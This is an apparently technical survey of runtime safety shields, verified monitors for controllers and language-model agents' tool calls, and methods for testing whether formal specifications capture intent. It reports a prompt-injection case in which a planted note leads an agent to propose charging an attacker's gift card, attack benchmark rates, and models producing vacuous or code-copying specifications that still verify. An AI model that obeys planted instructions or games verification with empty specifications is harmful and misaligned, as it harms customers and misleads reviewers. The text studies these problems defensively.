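A toy car drives along a line of squares with a wall at the end. Its speed is 0, 1, 2 or 3. On each turn it raises its speed by 1, keeps it or lowers it by 1, and then moves forward by as many squares as its new speed. If it moves, a tailwind may push it one square further. A state consists of the car's speed and the number of free squares before the wall.

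In round 1, the car at speed 2 can at best slow to 1, which takes it one or two squares forward. With 0 or 1 free squares it may hit the wall, so the algorithm removes those states. At speed 3 it can slow to 2 and move up to three squares, so the algorithm also removes the states with 0, 1 or 2 free squares. In round 2, the algorithm removes the states at speed 3 with 3 or 4 free squares. From these states the car will not hit the wall on the next turn, but the wind may leave it at speed 2 with 0 or 1 free squares, and round 1 removed those states. Round 3 removes nothing.

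The car now needs 2 free squares at speed 2 and 5 at speed 3. It needs 9 to speed up from 2 to 3, because the move may take 4 squares and must leave 5 free.

The remaining set is as large as it can be, since the environment can force a crash from any removed state. If the starting state was removed, no shield exists. The shield can replace a forbidden action with the permitted one that the controller rates highest. All of this depends on the list of things the environment can do. A wind that pushes the car two squares would break the guarantee. Goodall and Belardinelli note that designers usually make the list pessimistic for this reason, which limits classical shields to well-known environments or simple specifications.

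### A rule for braking

A real car drives at 20 m/s towards a fixed obstacle. Every 0.5 s its controller chooses between accelerating at 2 m/s² and braking at 6 m/s², which is the fallback.

Positions and speeds are now continuous, so an algorithm can't remove states one at a time, but a formula can describe the set that would remain. A car at speed v that brakes at b needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, so the set contains the states where the gap d is at least v²/(2b). At 20 m/s with b = 6 m/s², the minimum gap is 33.3 m.

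Suppose the car accelerates for one period.

- It covers 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 m.
- Its speed rises to 21 m/s.
- From that speed it needs 21²/12 = 36.75 m to stop.

The sum is 47 m, so the monitor allows acceleration only if the gap is at least 47 m. With a for the acceleration and T for the period, the general rule is

d ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b).

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) uses a water tank that must not overflow to explain why two simpler conditions are inadequate. The first is the safety property itself, which for the car is a gap above zero. A monitor checking it would detect a violation only at the moment of the crash. The second is the condition that the proof maintains, here a gap of at least the stopping distance. With a 40 m gap the car can still stop, so a monitor checking this condition would let it accelerate. Half a second later, the car would have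 29.75 m left and need 36.75 m to stop.

The 47 m rule keeps the car safe at every step if the car starts with d ≥ v²/(2b). The proof is by induction over the decisions, with the hypothesis that d ≥ v²/(2b) holds at one decision.

- **The car accelerates.** The rule allowed this, so after the car has covered vT + aT²/2, at least (v + aT)²/(2b) remains. That is exactly the stopping distance at the new speed.
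- **The car brakes and is still moving after 0.5 s.** It has covered vT − bT²/2, and its speed is v − bT. The remaining gap is at least v²/(2b) − vT + bT²/2, which equals (v − bT)²/(2b), again the stopping distance at the new speed.
- **The car brakes and stops within the period.** It has covered v²/(2b), which is no more than d.

In every case the car can still stop at the next decision. It can't hit the obstacle between decisions either, because the gap only shrinks during a period and is not negative at the end.

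Suppose rain reduces the car's braking to 4 m/s². Stopping from 21 m/s then takes 441/8 = 55.1 m, and the gap needed before accelerating rises to about 65.4 m. The monitor still assumes braking of 6 m/s², so it allows the car to accelerate at a gap of 50 m. Half a second later, the car is 39.75 m from the obstacle and moving at 21 m/s. The monitor then commands full braking, but the car hits the obstacle at about 11 m/s, or 40 km/h. If it had braked at 50 m, it would have stopped just as it reached the obstacle.

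The proof is still correct, but its assumption that b = 6 is now false. The designers could use b = 4 in the rule, but then the car would need a gap of 65.4 m before accelerating even on dry roads, and ice would make the assumption false again. The rule also needs a separate margin for errors in the measured gap. Methods such as conformal shielding set this margin from past sensor errors.

### Monitoring the model

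Since the proof is about a model, a second kind of monitor can check whether the car behaves like the model. Mitsch and Platzer's method, ModelPlex, derives such monitors automatically. Given a model with a safety proof, it uses a theorem prover to turn the model into a formula about measured values and to prove that any step satisfying the formula fits the model. It produces three kinds of monitor.

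- A controller monitor checks a command before it reaches the actuators. For the car, this is the 47 m rule.
- A model monitor compares each measured state with the one before. If the car brakes at 21 m/s, the model gives 18 m/s half a second later, and any other speed is a violation.
- A prediction monitor checks that a command would be safe until the next decision even if the physics differed from the model by up to a stated amount.

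On the wet road, the model monitor detects the problem too late. While the car accelerates, its motion fits the model, because rain has changed only the brakes. The mismatch appears in the first half second of braking, when the speed falls to 19 m/s instead of 18. By then the car is 29.75 m from the obstacle and needs about 45 m to stop. A short brake test further back would have revealed the problem in time.

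Mitsch and Platzer accept this limit. No monitor can guarantee safety if the real system can differ arbitrarily from the model, so their guarantee after a violation assumes a bound on the difference. In their simulation of the water tank, the controller ran every 2 s. After 4 s it chose too strong an inflow, and the controller monitor replaced the command before the valve moved. Between 12 and 14 s, Mitsch and Platzer added a small disturbance to the flow. The controller monitor didn't detect this because the controller's command was within the rules. The model monitor caught the deviation at 14 s, when the tank still had enough room for the fallback to prevent an overflow.

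The monitors need little computation. The controller monitor for a cruise control system contained 78 arithmetic, comparison and logical operations, and the theorem prover took 3.3 s to derive it along with its proof.

### Learning inside the rules

A proved model often permits several actions without indicating which is best. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), Fulton and Platzer let a learning program choose among them. At each step, a model monitor checks whether the last transition fitted the model. If it did, the program may choose only among the actions that the controller monitor allows. They proved that the program then reaches only safe states, even during training, as long as the model describes the environment accurately.

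They tested this on a simulated car following another car. After training, they ran the learned controller from every starting state in which a crash was avoidable.

| After 100,000 training steps | Crashes | Falls behind | Follows steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| With monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Without monitors | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The monitors prevented every crash, as the theorem requires. But from 96% of the starting states, the car braked so often that it lost the car ahead. Fulton and Platzer write that their method led to fewer such cases, but their table shows more than five times as many. Falling behind never breaks the model's rules because the model always permits the car to increase its distance from the car ahead.

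A further experiment broke the accuracy assumption by shifting the car's position, with a probability of 5%, in a way the model did not include. The theorem does not apply in this case. After the same amount of training, the controller crashed from 5 starting states with monitors and 10,561 without them. In a separate comparison, it crashed from 41 starting states when the probability was raised to 50%.

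When the model monitor reports a violation, their algorithm lets the learner take any action, on the grounds that the list of safe actions came from a model now known to be wrong. ModelPlex switches to the fallback instead. For the car on the wet road, the fallback is clearly better, since braking remains the best action even though the model overstates its effect. A free choice makes more sense where the model's error could make the fallback itself dangerous. Fulton and Platzer also tried rewarding the learner for returning to states that the model describes, which cut the 41 crashing states to 34.

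### Repairing a broken assumption

When an assumption about the environment fails, the system could also work out new rules. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues built a shield that does this in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The shield uses contracts written in GR(1), a restricted logic in which the assumption and the guarantee each consist of starting conditions, rules for each step, and goals to reach again and again. The restriction makes computing a shield fast enough to repeat during operation.

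The main example is a pump in a mine. It must run after high water and must stay off after methane, because pumping then could cause an explosion. The original contract assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two guarantees contradict each other and the shield has no permitted action left.

1. A monitor detects the violation and pauses normal operation.
2. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they fit what happened. Here it drops the assumption that high water and methane never coincide.
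3. A synthesis tool, which computes shields from contracts, checks whether a controller could still meet all the guarantees. Here none could, and the tool returns a strategy by which the environment forces a failure.
4. The learning program uses that strategy to weaken the guarantees. The pump now has to run only after high water without methane.
5. The synthesis tool computes a new shield from the repaired contract.

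Georgescu and colleagues trained controllers in a simulated mine where the original assumption held, and tested them in one where it didn't. With the adaptive shield, the controller followed the repaired rules in every test run. A fixed shield that enforced both original guarantees, and let any action through when they conflicted, failed in every run. A fixed controller computed from the repaired contract also followed the rules every time, but scored worse (−1,018 compared with −765), partly because a learned controller can pump when electricity is cheap.

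The success rate measures compliance with the repaired rules, which let the mine flood while methane is present. Georgescu and colleagues had to decide that an explosion is worse than a flood. In their other test, the video game Seaquest, a submarine began to use oxygen twice as fast as the contract assumed. The repair kept the guarantee that the oxygen never runs out and dropped the goal of rescuing divers at two of the depths. In the tests, the submarine always ran out of oxygen with the unrepaired shield and never did with the repaired one.

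The repair also starts only after the assumption has failed, so it helps only if the new rules can still work from the state the system is in by then. The submarine had 48 of its 64 units of oxygen left when the change began, but the car on the wet road had no such reserve and couldn't have paused.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026), the system learns the physics from experience instead of having them written down in advance. It uses a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of each of its predictions. The designers supply a simple backup controller and a region in which that controller can keep the system indefinitely. Before each action, the shield predicts what would happen if the system took the action and then handed over to the backup controller for a fixed number of steps. The prediction at each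 step is a region that should contain the true state with high probability. The shield allows the action if all these regions are safe and the last one lies inside the backup controller's region.

The resulting guarantee is a probability. If each step carries a risk of at most 0.0001, then 1,000 steps carry at most 0.1, so the system stays safe throughout with a probability of at least 0.9. This requires the system to start inside the backup controller's region and the learned model's uncertainty estimates to be accurate. In ten simulated tasks, Goodall recorded no violations at the end of training, but there were some early on, before the model had enough data. A system that learns on a real road would have those accidents. RECREG extends the approach to systems that have to learn their own backup controller. The strength of its guarantee depends on prior knowledge. The guarantee holds from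 the first step of training if the system has an exact model, but only once learning has converged if it has no model.

### Checking an agent's tool calls

Language-model agents act by calling tools, such as a function that issues a refund. A call can be well formed and still break a company's policy, and an attacker can plant instructions in the text an agent reads. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks every call against a policy written in Lean before the call reaches the tool.

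In one example, a customer wants to exchange an item, and an attacker has planted a note instructing the agent to charge the price difference to the attacker's gift card. The agent proposes that call. The monitor checks it against the company's database and its own record of past events, and ignores any claims by the agent or in the note. It rejects the call because the card isn't on the customer's account and the customer hasn't confirmed the exchange.

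A policy contains permits, requirements and prohibitions. The monitor allows a call only if at least one permit applies, every relevant requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and no data is missing or malformed. Rules can refer to the past, for instance by requiring the agent to have looked up an order before changing it. Sankar and colleagues proved in Lean that the program making this decision agrees with a separate mathematical definition of what the rules mean. Lean checks the proofs once, when it builds the policy, so proof checking doesn't delay calls.

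The guarantee is that the agent can't cause a change the policy forbids. It has three main conditions:

- the facts given to the monitor match the real database,
- every call with consequences goes through the monitor, and
- the Lean policy expresses what the company wants.

The last condition is very important. *NOMOS* (2026), which presents a similar gate, warns that a layer with no judgement will carry out a defective policy exactly as written.

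Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models on simulated customer service for shops, airlines and telecoms. Without the monitor, the agents made at least 33 database-changing calls that the policy forbids, and with it they made none. The theorem guarantees that zero, so the result mainly confirms that the monitor was in the right place. It is more informative that a language model acting as judge found violations of the original written policy in 9.7% of conversations without the monitor and 6.5% with it. Some of the remaining violations may be the judge's mistakes, but the Lean version also covers only the parts of the written policy that a check on tool calls can enforce.

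The monitor had little effect on task completion in these tests when it identified the rule an agent had broken. Agents completed 70.9% of tasks, compared with 72.7% without the monitor, a difference that was not statistically significant. They completed 68.9% when the monitor refused an action without identifying the rule.

Sankar and colleagues also ran a benchmark of deliberate attacks, in which the monitor cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. It also cut the completion rate of legitimate tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%. The agents had permission to read records but not to change anything, so they could not finish any task that required a change. Completion stayed the same in telecoms, where the legitimate tasks required no changes.

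### Safe but never finished

Those agents followed their policy but left most of their work undone, much like the simulated car that lost the car ahead. Goodall's shield produced a more extreme case with a simulated one-legged robot that was supposed to hop forward. The shield overrode the learned controller at every step, so the robot never used what it had learned about hopping. The robot never fell, and it collected the full reward for staying upright.

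Sometimes the rule blocks every way to the goal. Suppose the car from the braking example stands still, 0.3 m from a wall, and has to reach a charging socket 0.1 m from the wall. Half a second of acceleration would take it 0.25 m forward, and stopping would take another 0.08 m, for a total of 0.33 m. The monitor will therefore always block the car from moving. Adding a gentler acceleration to the car's options would solve this.

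In other cases the shield allows the controller to make progress, but the controller never does. The braking rule always permits braking, so a controller that only brakes satisfies the rule forever. "The car eventually arrives" is a liveness property, a requirement that something good happens at some point. Like "eventually 1" in Abadi and Lamport's example, it doesn't fail at any particular instant. At each decision the car could still arrive later, so a shield would never have to step in.

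GR(1) shields keep a system from getting stuck by forbidding actions that lead to states from which it can no longer reach its goals. Georgescu and colleagues state that this keeps the goals achievable but doesn't force the controller to pursue them. When they added the goal that high water always clears eventually, no controller could guarantee it, because methane might stay forever. They therefore had to assume that two consecutive steps without methane occur infinitely often. No finite record can refute this assumption, since the two steps could always come later. It therefore fails Li and colleagues' falsifiability test, and a monitor can only warn that the wait has been unusually long. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) adds that, in general, not every verified property can be monitored directly at run time.

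*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has language-model agents plan ahead to reduce dead ends. The agent first writes a plan in a small formal language, and Dafny checks that the plan follows the policy and that every unfinished state has at least one available next step. During execution, a monitor still checks each call. If it blocks one, the agent can look up the remaining steps of the plan. On 207 tasks, the agents never broke the formal policy, and on average they completed 1.7 times as many tasks as agents using the best alternative method. A plan may still end with the agent stopping because it can't proceed safely, so the check rules out getting stuck halfway but doesn't guarantee that the agent completes the task, such as giving a customer a refund.

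Proving that a system reaches its goal takes a separate argument. According to Mitsch, in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, such a proof requires finding either a finite series of actions that reaches the goal or a quantity that measures progress towards it. Designers can also replace "eventually" with a deadline. "High water clears within 20 steps" fails at a definite moment, so a shield can enforce it by ordering the pump to start while there is still time. The assumption about methane then needs a deadline as well, and a monitor can detect when that assumption fails.

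## Testing whether the formal specification says what was meant

All the checkers described so far compare a proposal with a specification. If the specification leaves out something that people wanted, a sound checker can accept a program that is useless to them. Suppose someone wants a sorting program and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. In Dafny, this program meets the specification:

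```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The `ensures` line compares every pair of positions in b. The program returns an empty list for every input, and an empty list has no pairs, so the condition always holds. Dafny accepts the program, and the proof is valid. A program that always returned [7] would also pass.

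Adding a second condition, `ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)`, fixes the specification. A multiset records which elements a list contains and how often each one occurs, so the output now has to be a rearrangement of the input. If the condition used `set` instead, which ignores how often elements occur, a program could turn [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2]. Together, the two conditions allow exactly one output for each list of integers. When a program sorts customers by age, however, equivalent conditions would allow customers of the same age to appear in any order. If those customers should keep their original order, the specification needs a third condition.

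### What can be wrong with a specification

The ascending-order specification is too weak because it rules out some wrong outputs but allows others. An empty specification rules out nothing. For example, the condition `ensures |b| >= 0` refers to the result, but any program satisfies it because every list has a length of at least 0.

Contradictory assumptions also allow any program to pass verification. Suppose one engineer adds the precondition that all numbers in the list are positive, and another adds the precondition that the list ends with a 0. No list meets both. Dafny has to prove the postcondition only for inputs that meet the preconditions, so it accepts the method whatever it does. Other Dafny code can't call the method, but Python code can still call the compiled version, and the proof guarantees nothing about the result.

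A specification can also be precise and satisfiable but wrong. If someone types `>=` instead of `<=` in the sorting example, Dafny will only verify code that sorts in descending order.

The effect of a mistake in a specification depends on where it is. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a program that receives a sorted list and a number, and must return the leftmost position of that number, or −1 if it is absent. The paper gives four faulty specifications, which affect a proof as follows.

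| Faulty specification | Effect on verification |
|---|---|
| Requires each number in the list to be larger than the one before | The proof succeeds, but doesn't cover lists with repeated numbers |
| Doesn't require the list to be in order | A correct binary search fails |
| Doesn't allow the answer −1 | A correct program fails |
| Allows any position where the number occurs | A program that returns the wrong occurrence passes |

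If a correct program fails verification, someone will probably investigate, but the faults in the top and bottom rows give no warning. An automatic repair loop can also turn a noticeable fault into a silent one. For example, suppose the sorting specification requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input in strictly ascending order. No program can satisfy this for [2, 1, 2], so verification fails until the model adds the precondition "no repeated numbers".

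A specification that leaves a blank for the proposer to fill in can also be met without doing what was meant. Reservoir's description of Comparator, a tool that compares a Lean proof with a trusted challenge file, gives an example. The challenge asks the solver to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, by supplying a statement called `ChallengeSolution` and proving that the hypothesis is true exactly when `ChallengeSolution` is. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but a solver can define `ChallengeSolution` as the Riemann hypothesis itself. The proof then takes one step, since every statement is equivalent to itself, and Comparator correctly accepts it even though it doesn't settle the hypothesis.

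### How often language models get specifications wrong

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) argues that the word "verified" covers three separate questions, which it calls surfaces: whether the verifier accepted the program (A), whether the proof is tied to the specification (B), and whether the specification captures the requirement (C). Two examples about finding the largest number in a list show how the answers can differ. In the first, the specification file contains a good definition of "largest", but the method has no postcondition that mentions it. Dafny accepts this program, so it passes on A but fails on B. In the second, the postcondition uses the definition, but the definition only requires the result to be at least 0. A program that returns 0 for [5, 3, 7] therefore passes on A and B but fails on C.

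To measure the gap between A and B, Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt a 2025 system in which a language model writes Dafny code that a compiler then translates into Python. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7, ten times on each of 164 short programming tasks. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 programs. Only 5.3% of the accepted programs had a postcondition, and 1.9% had one that referred to a definition in the specification. The model probably copied the example in the system's prompt, which had no postcondition. Most of the programs probably worked, since about 93% passed the benchmark's basic tests, but the proofs added very little evidence of this. The 1.9% figure does not measure the share of meaningful proofs, because it leaves out good postconditions written directly into the method and includes any that refer to a definition that is true of everything.

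Their own system rejects any component whose postcondition doesn't use the specification. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests on one set of Rust tasks, and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed on another. Some of these failures may come from the translation into Rust or from bad tests. Of the 1,316 programs in the second set that passed the hidden tests, only 535 also passed a set of checks that included running the postcondition on correct and incorrect outputs. The other programs may work today, but if someone later introduces an error while editing one, verification against a weak specification may miss it.

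These systems write the program and the specification together. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead started with existing programs that might be wrong. They collected 1,403 C programs that people had written for 500 contest problems, and 903 of the programs gave wrong answers. They gave three language models the problem statement and a program, without indicating whether the program was correct, and had them write a specification. A verifier then checked the program against the specification. Verification should fail if the program is wrong and the specification is faithful.

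Each model wrote a well-formed specification that was classified as faithful for only about a quarter of the wrong programs. The classification came from running the specifications on up to 40 test cases, and it agreed only moderately with human judgement. It left 303 of GPT-5.5's 727 well-formed specifications unclassified, so the true share could be higher.

The verifier accepted the program in 185 of the 2,709 attempts on wrong programs. In 74 of these cases, the specification was too weak to expose the error. In the other 111, the model had based the specification on what the faulty code did. The verifier accepted the program in 277 of the 1,500 attempts on correct programs. At these rates, if correct and wrong programs were equally common, about 27% of accepted programs would be wrong. For GPT-5.5 alone, the figure would be about 13%.

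Specifications that copy the program are also easier to verify. When the models were given a correct program without the problem statement, their specifications verified 22.7% of the time. Adding the problem statement lowered the rate to 18.5%. In one problem, a diamond of cells grows by adding all the neighbours of its existing cells, and the program computes the number of cells as 2n(n − 1) + 1. From the code alone, GPT-5.5 wrote a specification that repeated this formula, so the verifier only had to check the formula against itself. With the problem statement, the model described the growth step by step, which is closer to what the user asked for, but the verifier couldn't prove that the formula follows from that description. Ranking specifications by how often they verify therefore favours copies of the code.

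Feedback from the verifier has a similar effect. Wang and colleagues tested a system that revises the specification after each failure and can stop early if a language model judges the specification faithful. Across the three models, the success rate on wrong programs rose from 25.0% to 29.5%, but GPT-5.5 did best after one round of repair and then got worse.

Agarwal and colleagues gave models only the problem statement, with no program to copy. Their benchmark has 581 tasks from the programming-contest site Codeforces. An agent writes a precondition and a postcondition for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, and can try them on sample cases before submitting. The specification must then give the right verdict on every hidden test. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8% of the tasks, other leading models on 51.1% to 57.8%, and open models on 21.5% to 25.5%. Agents often failed to specify problems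 for which they could write correct code.

Models seem much less likely to weaken a specification when they start from a formal one. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) tested three older models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, on 303 C functions. VeriFast verifies programs that manage their own memory, and the models had to supply the many helper annotations it needs. Each function came in three versions, with its behaviour described in ordinary language, in a formal contract, or in a formal contract with extra detail for the proof. VeriFast accepted 31.4% of the 2,727 results. The models were allowed to change the contracts and weakened 116 of them, all but two in the 909 results that started from ordinary language.

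### When a model translates each question into logic

Some systems use a language model to translate each requirement or question into logic, and then a solver to do the reasoning. If the solver is sound, its answer is right for the formula it received. But it can't check whether the formula matches the original sentence, because its only input is the formula.

Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, translate requirements into linear temporal logic, a notation for rules about what happens over time. Take the requirement that whenever a sensor detects an obstacle, it must eventually calibrate. With q for "detects an obstacle", s for "calibrates", **G** for "always" and **F** for "eventually", the correct formula is

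**G**(q → **F** s).

Moving one bracket gives

(**G** q) → **F** s,

which requires calibration only if the sensor detects an obstacle at every moment forever. A sensor that detects one obstacle and never calibrates breaks the first formula and satisfies the second.

Before releasing a formula, the system checks that some behaviour satisfies it and some behaviour violates it. These checks catch contradictions and empty specifications, but both formulas above pass them. In tests on held-out data from a collection of 218,871 requirements, 86.2% of outputs passed the checks, but only 27.8% had the same meaning as the reference formula. So about two thirds of the formulas that passed had a different meaning from the reference. In a sample of 100 such errors, 41% came from misplaced scope, as in the sensor example, and 28% from confusing similar operators such as "until" and "weak until". The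 translator, a small model with 3 billion parameters, did better than the general-purpose models in the comparison. Those models date from 2024, so the 27.8% is a poor guide to what current models can do, though the two checks would have the same limits with any model.

*VeriTrans* (Liu et al., 2026) adds a check on meaning. GPT-4o-mini translates a set of conditions into a formula, and a solver determines whether all the conditions can hold at once. The model then translates the formula back into English, and the system measures how similar the wording is to the original. On 2,100 puzzles, the solver gave the right answer 94.5% of the time. Keeping only translations with a similarity of at least 75% removed about a third of the puzzles, but accuracy on the rest was 94.2%, so the filter did not make the answers more reliable.

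The formulas matched the reference in 98.3% of cases with a similarity score of 90% or more, but in only 54.1% of cases with a score below 70%. Across all the puzzles, about 84% of the formulas matched. Since 94.5% of the answers were right, roughly one puzzle in ten got the right answer from a formula that didn't match, which can easily happen when the only possible answers are yes and no. The system was right on 99.8% of the puzzles whose conditions could all hold together, but on only 89.1% of those with a contradiction. Leaving out a condition can make a contradiction disappear, so omissions may explain part of this difference. Missing a contradiction is the more dangerous error for someone checking a set of requirements for conflicts. Liu and colleagues state that the round trip tests whether the translation is stable, not whether it is correct. Comparing words is also a crude measure,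 since "the alarm must sound" and "the alarm must not sound" differ by only one word.

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks apply the approach to written policies. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (Livshits, 2026) describes the underlying framework, ARC, by Bayless and colleagues. A language model first translates the policy into logic, with a person's help if needed. To check a statement, the system can translate it into logic several times, test whether the translations are logically equivalent, and use the logical form of the policy to decide whether the statement is valid. In benchmarks, ARC's soundness was above 99%, meaning it almost never classified an invalid statement as valid.

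Repeating the translation helps with random slips but not with a mistake in the formal policy. Suppose a shop allows returns "within 30 days" and means 30 days from delivery, but the formal policy counts from purchase. A customer asks to return a parcel that arrived 5 days ago, 33 days after the purchase. The translations of the question can all be equivalent, and the solver will correctly conclude from the formal policy that the customer is too late.

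### Tests for a specification

In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) uses the title phrase to mean translating what a user wants into specifications that a program can check. He regards testing those specifications as the main bottleneck, because only the user knows what was intended. These range from single examples, through conditions that a program checks each time it runs and full logical contracts, to special-purpose languages from which a tool can generate correct code. Partial specifications are already useful. Postconditions written by language models caught one in eight of a collection of real bugs from large Java projects. Simpler specifications can also test more complex ones. For instance, an example can expose a faulty contract before anyone tries to prove a program correct.

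Lahiri describes a way to test a specification without having the program. The method checks that the specification accepts an input with its correct output, then alters the output and checks whether the specification rejects it. For the sorting program, the input could be [3, 1, 2], with [1, 2, 3] as the correct output and [1, 3, 2], [1, 2], [] and [1, 2, 4] as the altered ones. The ascending-order condition rejects only [1, 3, 2]. Adding the multiset condition makes the specification reject all four, but so does adding the faulty `set` condition instead, because none of these lists contains a repeated number. Only an example like [2, 1, 2] with the incorrect output [1, 2] would expose that fault.

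The choice of examples therefore strongly affects which faults testing finds. Agarwal and colleagues used "hacks", inputs that Codeforces contestants had devised to break each other's programs, and found faults that the official tests had missed. Fewer specifications passed as the tests became more numerous and more varied.

Preconditions need their own tests. Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, wrote a small contract for a program that receives an integer x and must return a larger integer y. They kept the correct postcondition, y > x, but set the precondition to "false". The postcondition accepted all six correct outputs and rejected all six wrong ones, yet the contract allowed none of the three inputs it was supposed to cover. Separately testing which inputs the precondition accepts exposes the problem.

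A test can also fail because of an error in the testing software. Nair and colleagues had GPT-5.6 write Lean specifications for 350 tasks in four different set-ups. Behavioural tests were available for 189 of the tasks, which gave 756 attempts. Of these, 185 passed and 469 didn't. The test software had an error in 357 of the 469, and the other 112 didn't provide enough evidence to confirm that the specification was wrong. One set-up scored zero on every task for which it had a score, entirely because of such errors.

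Comparing these studies requires checking how each defines "sound". Lahiri calls a specification sound if it accepts all correct behaviour, while Agarwal and colleagues use the word in nearly the opposite sense, for a specification that accepts only correct behaviour.

Another test is to break the program on purpose and run the verifier again. If Dafny still accepts the sorting program after its body is replaced with `b := []`, the specification is too weak. This test also reveals contradictory preconditions, because they let every broken program pass. A rejection is harder to interpret. In Wang and colleagues' study, verification failed for 95% of GPT-5.5's well-formed specifications of wrong programs, although only 32% of those specifications counted as faithful. It also failed for 67% of the model's well-formed specifications of correct programs, often because the proof was too hard for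 the verifier. A rejection is informative only if the original program passes and the failed condition is the one the change should have violated. The method can test only for errors that a person or tool introduces.

An engineer can also try to prove facts that should follow from the specification alone. For example, if b is a sorted version of a, the two should have the same length. If the specification only requires b to be in ascending order, the proof fails and shows that the multiset condition is missing. For tasks with a single right answer, a stronger test is to prove that any two outputs that satisfy the specification for the same input are equal, which rules out specifications that are too weak. The simplest way to check that preconditions don't contradict each other is to find one realistic input that meets all of them.

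A wrong specification can pass many such tests. For example, a sorting specification that mistakenly requires descending order can still require the output to have the same length as the input and allow only one output per input. The mistake shows up only when someone tries to prove that the first element is the smallest, or looks at an example.

Comparing a specification with another one for the same task avoids having to think of its consequences one by one. *VerusEval* (2026) uses the Verus verifier to try to prove that a generated contract is at least as strong as a reference contract, and also that it is no stronger. It covers 13,716 generated items over 762 tasks. Unlike examples, such proofs cover all inputs, but they depend on the reference being correct. Nair and colleagues found a faulty reference in a benchmark task about the area of a triangle. Its author had put the rule for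 triangles with a non-zero base inside a condition that applies only when the base is zero. For a base of 2 and a height of 3, the reference therefore accepts an area of 999. The model's specification correctly requires 3, but scoring it against this reference would have counted it as a mistake.

Without a reference, one can compare several independent translations of the same sentence. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) presents VERIMED, which does this with a solver that produces a concrete case when translations differ. If they keep differing, the sentence is probably ambiguous. VERIMED also looks for requirements that contradict each other or whose trigger can never occur. In a published specification for a dialysis machine, it flagged 2 of the 64 requirements as redundant.

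Agreement between the translations is weaker evidence than disagreement. Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list, which for [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] could mean keeping one 2 or removing both. He notes that a language model will typically keep one. If every translation comes from a model that does this, the translations will all agree, and a user who wanted both removed will get no warning.

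*AfterVibe* (Paltenghi and Chandra, 2026) uses a related test for specifications in ordinary language. An AI agent rebuilds a program from its specification, without seeing the original code or the conversation that produced it, and the system compares the two programs. Across 72 software projects at a company, the rebuilt programs scored 5.06 out of 6 on average, and 5.74 after the system improved the specifications. In one case, a program rebuilt from the developer's own summary scored only 0.5, partly because the summary didn't distinguish between failing to read a record and failing to delete it. The test is good at finding omissions like this, but it uses the original program as the standard, so it would preserve any misunderstanding already in the code.

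All these methods eventually depend on a person who knows what the system is for, and that person can miss errors. Lahiri describes a specification for finding the elements that two lists have in common, which expert reviewers had labelled "strong". It required only that every element of the result be in both lists and that none be repeated, so an empty list always satisfies it. Automated tests exposed this flaw, along with several labelling and consistency errors that the reviewers had missed. Fan and colleagues had at least two people judge whether each contract kept its original meaning. Their agreement was only fair, and most of the difficulty came from ambiguous descriptions in ordinary language. A language model is not a safe substitute for human reviewers, since one acting as judge in tests by Agarwal and colleagues missed 26% of the faults that running the specifications had exposed.

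Livshits adds that developers who use AI to write code tend to accept every change by default, and he expects them to treat specifications the same way. That makes the design of the review important. TiCoder, a system Lahiri describes, asks users about specific outputs instead of having them read formulas. It generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they differ, and asks the user whether a particular output is right. For example, it asks whether the common elements of [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should be [2, 2]. A user who says no has settled that the result shouldn't contain repeats. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. The tasks were small benchmark problems, and the questions cover only differences among the candidate programs.

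For larger programs, reviewers can read much less by concentrating on properties that hold for a whole module. Lahiri reports that one well-chosen property of a data structure, such as a list always staying in order, can replace hundreds of specifications of individual functions.

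## Supporting assumptions about sensors, inputs and surroundings

At 20 m/s, the monitor for the braking car allows acceleration only if the gap to the obstacle is at least 47 m. The monitor relies on a reading of the gap, which in many cars comes from a neural network that interprets camera images. Suppose the reading is 50 m but the true gap is 46 m. The monitor allows acceleration, and the car accelerates for half a second. It is then 35.75 m from the obstacle and needs 36.75 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 3.5 m/s (12 km/h), even though the monitor followed its rule and the brakes worked as specified.

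Requiring a reading of 51 m fixes this if the sensor never overstates the gap by more than 4 m, because the true gap is then at least 47 m. The car will sometimes brake unnecessarily, since if the sensor understates the gap by 4 m, the car can't accelerate until the true gap is 55 m. The margin covers only errors in distance. If the speedometer shows 20 m/s when the car is doing 21 m/s, the car needs a gap of 51.1 m, so an error of 1 m/s uses up the whole margin.

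The guarantee now depends on an assumption about a learned component. Engineers first have to work out exactly what the safety proof requires. They can then support the assumption with a proof about the network, statistics from test data, or a monitor that detects when the assumption fails.

### Deriving the assumption from the safety proof

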